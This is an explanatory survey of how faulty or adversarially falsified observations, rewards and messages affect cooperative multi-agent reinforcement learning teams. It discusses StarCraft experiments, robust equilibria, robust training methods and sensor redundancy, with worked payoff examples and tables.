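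Noisy observations can sometimes help learning agents cooperate. In one study, two agents repeatedly faced one of two equally likely games. One was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does. The other was a stag hunt, in which cooperating is best if the partner cooperates too. When both agents could see which game they were in, they learned to defect in the prisoner's dilemma. A little noise in both agents' observations made the results worse, but above a critical level of noise, mutual cooperation in both games became stable, and the agents could earn an average of 5 each, more than they had with perfect observations.

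Some made-up payoffs show why. Suppose that mutual cooperation earns each agent 5 in either game, and that defecting against a cooperator earns 7 in the prisoner's dilemma and 1 in the stag hunt. An agent that is sure it is in the prisoner's dilemma gains 2 by defecting. If its observation is wrong with probability ν, defecting earns

7(1 − ν) + ν = 7 − 6ν

on average, which is less than 5 once ν is above 1/3. The agent then does better to cooperate even when it observes a prisoner's dilemma, as long as its partner also cooperates.

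This doesn't contradict Blackwell's theorem either, because the noise also changes what the partner does. If only one agent received better information and its partner kept cooperating, that agent would gain, but if both received it, both would start to defect and end up worse off.

Barfuss and Mann added noise to only one agent's observations. At high noise, that agent learned to cooperate in both games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent with accurate observations defected and earned an average reward above 5 by exploiting its partner's cooperation.

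## How one agent's faulty observations affect the others

In a team with a shared reward, one agent's false readings usually reduce the reward for every agent, unlike in Barfuss and Mann's example, where the noisy agent's partner benefited. The false readings change that agent's actions, which change the states and rewards its teammates encounter. If the teammates are still learning, the changed rewards also enter their training data, even though their own sensors work perfectly.

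### Teams that have finished training

In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) measured this effect in the video game StarCraft II. Five units, trained to fight as a team using QMIX, a form of centralised training with decentralised execution, faced five opponents of the same types. The researchers falsified one unit's observations and did not alter those of the other four.

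The team's win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%, and its average reward fell from 20 to 9.4. The researchers also took direct control of the same unit for comparison:

| Behaviour of the fifth unit | Games won | Average team reward |
|---|---|---|
| Acts as trained | 99.8% | 20.00 |
| Acts at random | 3.4% | 11.10 |
| Takes the most harmful actions found | 0% | 9.35 |

(The paper gives the normal win rate as 98.9% in one place and 99.8% in another.) False readings did almost as much harm as full control of the unit. Another method of falsifying the readings changed them by more than twice as much in total, but the team earned a higher reward (11.6), so the size of the error was again a poor predictor of the damage.

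The team lost nearly every game when one unit merely acted at random, so it could hardly spare a member. In replays, the misled unit walked away and hid until the other four were almost beaten. Much of the loss may therefore come from fighting four against five. Games without the fifth unit would have shown how much, but Lin and colleagues report none.

There is some evidence that working teammates start to act badly too. *Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (2022) describes a StarCraft game in which one unit began to act at random and a second, working unit then stopped taking sensible actions. This is only one example, but it is plausible because an erratic partner creates situations that a unit trained with competent partners has rarely encountered. The damage also depends on which agent has the faulty sensor, as *SIGMA* (2026) notes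 in its summary of earlier work.

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports 82,620 experiments on 18 simulated tasks involving robot hands, small drones, road traffic and power grids. The researchers trained teams on true observations, fixed their policies, and then added errors either to every agent's observations or to just one agent's, with the maximum error twice as large in the second case. Teams that performed well under one kind of error did not reliably perform well under the other. Teams that performed well with true observations also tended to perform well under mild errors, but this correlation weakened as the errors did more harm.

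The study measures recovery separately, by starting a new episode from the state a team had reached under errors and giving every agent true readings from then on. Some teams coped with continuing errors but could not recover from an unusual state, while others recovered well but failed if the errors continued. Repairing a sensor therefore doesn't always end the harm, because the whole team has to continue from the state the error left it in.

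Researchers disagree about whether training a team to withstand wrong actions also protects it from wrong readings. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) argues that it does, because a false reading does harm by changing the agent's action. Its method, EIR-MAPPO, withstood observation errors that were not part of its training. The larger study, which shares several authors, cites EIR-MAPPO as an example of robustness to wrong actions that does not carry over to wrong readings. One possible explanation is that preparing for a single misbehaving teammate helps little when every agent misreads the situation at once.

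### Teams that are still learning

A fault in one agent's sensor can cause a lasting mistake in another agent's policy. Suppose two agents earn a team reward of 1 if they go to the same side, and a lamp shows both of them which side to choose. The second agent can instead take a safe option that earns the team 0.75 whatever the first agent does. The first agent always goes to the side its sensor reports, but the sensor misreads the lamp 40% of the time. The second agent reads the lamp perfectly, but following it earns only 0.60 on average, so the second agent learns to take the safe option.

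An engineer then repairs the first agent's sensor. Following the lamp would now earn 1, but the second agent's estimate is still 0.60. With a learning rate of 0.1, it has to follow the lamp five more times before the estimate passes 0.75. If it explores in 10% of rounds and picks at random among following the lamp, going the other way and playing safe, those five tries will take about 150 rounds.

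The team may never recover if the first agent is also learning. While its partner plays safe, the first agent's choice has no effect on the reward, so the reward no longer reinforces following the lamp. If both agents had been following the lamp under fixed policies, the repair would have restored the full reward at once.

Agents that train one shared network can also harm each other's learning through that network. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that observe only recent actions and learn whether to cooperate with their neighbours. Four cooperating neighbours might indicate stable cooperation early in training, but later the same observation might be a chance event among agents that mostly defect.

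Adding the level of exploration and the stage of training to each observation delayed the collapse of cooperation at every level of exploration. Missing information was therefore part of the cause, but not all of it, because the agents still had to share one network.

False rewards can mislead a whole team during training. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested this in StarCraft by falsifying rewards, mostly when they rose sharply, such as when an opponent died. The units learned to avoid being killed but not to kill opponents, and they won no games.

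### Which robust solutions exist

*What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) extends the single-agent model of false observations to teams. Each agent has its own adversary, which can falsify only the state that agent observes.

The main example has two agents, two states and a shared reward. In state 1 the agents receive a reward of 1 if they choose the same action, and in state 2 they receive 1 if they choose different actions. The state changes only when they choose the same action. In one optimal solution, the first agent always chooses A, while the second chooses A in state 1 and B in state 2. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the total discounted reward is 100.

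If the second agent's sensor swaps the two states, the team earns nothing. The first agent loses its entire reward even though it ignores its own readings and acts correctly.

| Joint policy | Worst-case value from state 1 | From state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect solution for true readings | 0 | 0 |
| Always choose different actions | 0 | 100 |
| Always choose the same action | 50.25 | 49.75 |
| Both toss a coin each time | 50 | 50 |

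As in the single-agent example of three states in a ring, no policy is best from every starting state.

A robust Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium among the agents and their adversaries that holds whichever state the game starts in. Han and colleagues prove that some games have no such equilibrium. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty* (He, Han and colleagues, 2023) states that one exists if rewards are bounded, there are finitely many states and actions, the rules don't change over time, all agents share one reward, and each choice an adversary can make in a given state produces a different reading.

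A small game shows that these assumptions are not enough. A light is red or green and never changes, and the team earns 1 per step if its first agent presses the matching button. The adversary can make this agent see either colour. If the light is red, always pressing red earns the full reward whatever the agent sees, so an equilibrium policy must also earn the full reward when the light is red. The same applies to green.

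The agent must therefore press the right button in both cases, which is possible only if its readings still reveal the colour. But then the adversary can gain by showing, when the light is red, what it normally shows when the light is green. The game meets all five assumptions and has no robust equilibrium, so the existence theorem must need a further condition. (The example that Han and colleagues give for their own theorem also fails, because two agents that both toss coins are in equilibrium there. The light game proves the theorem instead.)

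Some games can still have a robust equilibrium. In a two-player test game, He and colleagues found one in which both players choose their actions by coin toss. Its value is 50, compared with 100 when readings are true, and their version of Q-learning reached 49.99. As false readings became more frequent, the coin-tossing players' rewards stayed steady, while the rewards of players using an ordinary equilibrium fell.

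If there are finitely many states and actions, there is always a policy with the best worst-case value averaged over the possible starting states. Han and colleagues call this a robust agent policy. Their proof relies on the worst-case average changing smoothly with the policy, which means it reaches a maximum. Of the policies in the table, always choosing different actions is best if the team starts in state 2 more than half the time, and always choosing the same action is best if it starts there less than half the time.

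### What robust training gained

Han and colleagues turned this idea into a training method, RMA3C, in which each agent learns alongside an adversary that falsifies the agent's readings. In one test, three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding. The table gives average rewards over 2,000 episodes, and less negative rewards are better. M3DDPG is a version of MADDPG that prepares agents for changes in other agents' policies.

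| Method | True readings | Random errors | Errors chosen by trained adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | −389 | −488 | −538 |
| M3DDPG | −391 | −479 | −516 |
| MAPPO | −382 | −524 | −572 |
| RMA3C | – | −390 | −401 |

In the landmark task, RMA3C's reward under the adversaries' errors was 22% better than the best alternative's. Those adversaries had trained with RMA3C's own agents, so the result doesn't show how the agents would handle an unfamiliar kind of fault. The paper's headline gain of 54% comes from a different task and is measured against the weakest method there.

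The robust method of He and colleagues also did best in nearly every task when adversaries chose the errors. With true readings, it did best in only one of the five main tasks and in a larger version of that task, so protection against errors tended to lower performance when the sensors worked. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) reports that robust training need not lower a team's performance in its training environment and sometimes raises it, but that method prepares agents for a changed environment, not for false readings.

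Training against an adversary can also make agents too cautious, as *Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints* (2025) points out. In a survey of attacks and defences, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023) warn that such training may protect agents only against the attack they trained on.

### Lost and altered messages

Agents that share readings can suffer from faults in the messages as well as in the sensors. The type of fault affects how much the two robots that lift a beam earn. They earn 0.40 per attempt if one robot sends its 90% accurate reading to the other and both follow it. In a variation of this case, some messages fail and the sender doesn't know which.

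| Share of messages that fail | Lost, receiver waits | Lost, receiver uses its own sensor | Altered to the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.31 | −0.14 |
| 20% | −0.18 | 0.22 | −0.68 |

Lost messages are harmful because the sender may lift alone. Altered messages are worse because they can make either robot lift alone, and the receiver has no sign that anything is wrong. If the receiver waits whenever a message is missing, never lifting becomes the better policy once about 14% of messages are lost. If the receiver uses its own sensor instead of waiting, that threshold rises to about 44%.

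Communication can hurt an agent even when every message arrives. In *Goal-Oriented Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Agent Teams* (2025), an agent's performance gradually declined after it began to communicate and coordinate with a weaker partner. The researchers suggest that the partner held it back, though they did not test this separately.

### Redundancy and shared faults

A teammate's reading can expose or replace a bad one if the two sensors fail independently. For example, if three sensors are each 90% accurate on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. When all three agree, they are wrong 0.14% of the time.

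Now suppose each sensor is still 90% accurate, but half of its errors come from a fault that affects all three at once, such as a false satellite signal. The majority is then right 94.2% of the time, and adding more sensors of the same kind cannot raise this above 95%. The chance that three agreeing sensors are wrong is 5.8%, about 40 times higher than if their errors were independent. Because a shared fault makes the sensors agree, agents that treat agreement as confirmation will be most confident when such a fault has misled them all.

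Experiments by He and colleagues give some support to redundancy over time. When their robust agents used several recent readings instead of just the latest, average rewards rose in all five tasks, in one case from 5.71 to 7.72. *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (2025) applies the same principle to cooperating vehicles. Each vehicle checks its readings against patterns in the vehicles' movements across space and time, and replaces any readings that don't fit.

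The evidence on shared faults is less direct. In the study of 82,620 experiments, giving all agents the same policy often made them less robust and less able to recover, although it helped when the agents were alike. The researchers suggest that a shared policy is more vulnerable when errors affect other agents. However, none of these experiments compares independent sensors with a shared sensor or channel that fails.

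Fitting robots with different sensors makes shared faults less likely, but it causes a problem if all the robots run the same policy. *DC-Ada* (2026) considers a team whose shared policy was trained with one standard set of sensors and then stays fixed, while the robots' actual sensors differ from that standard and from each other. The policy may stay fixed because the robots' own computers can't retrain it, or because engineers want to keep coordination behaviour they have already checked.
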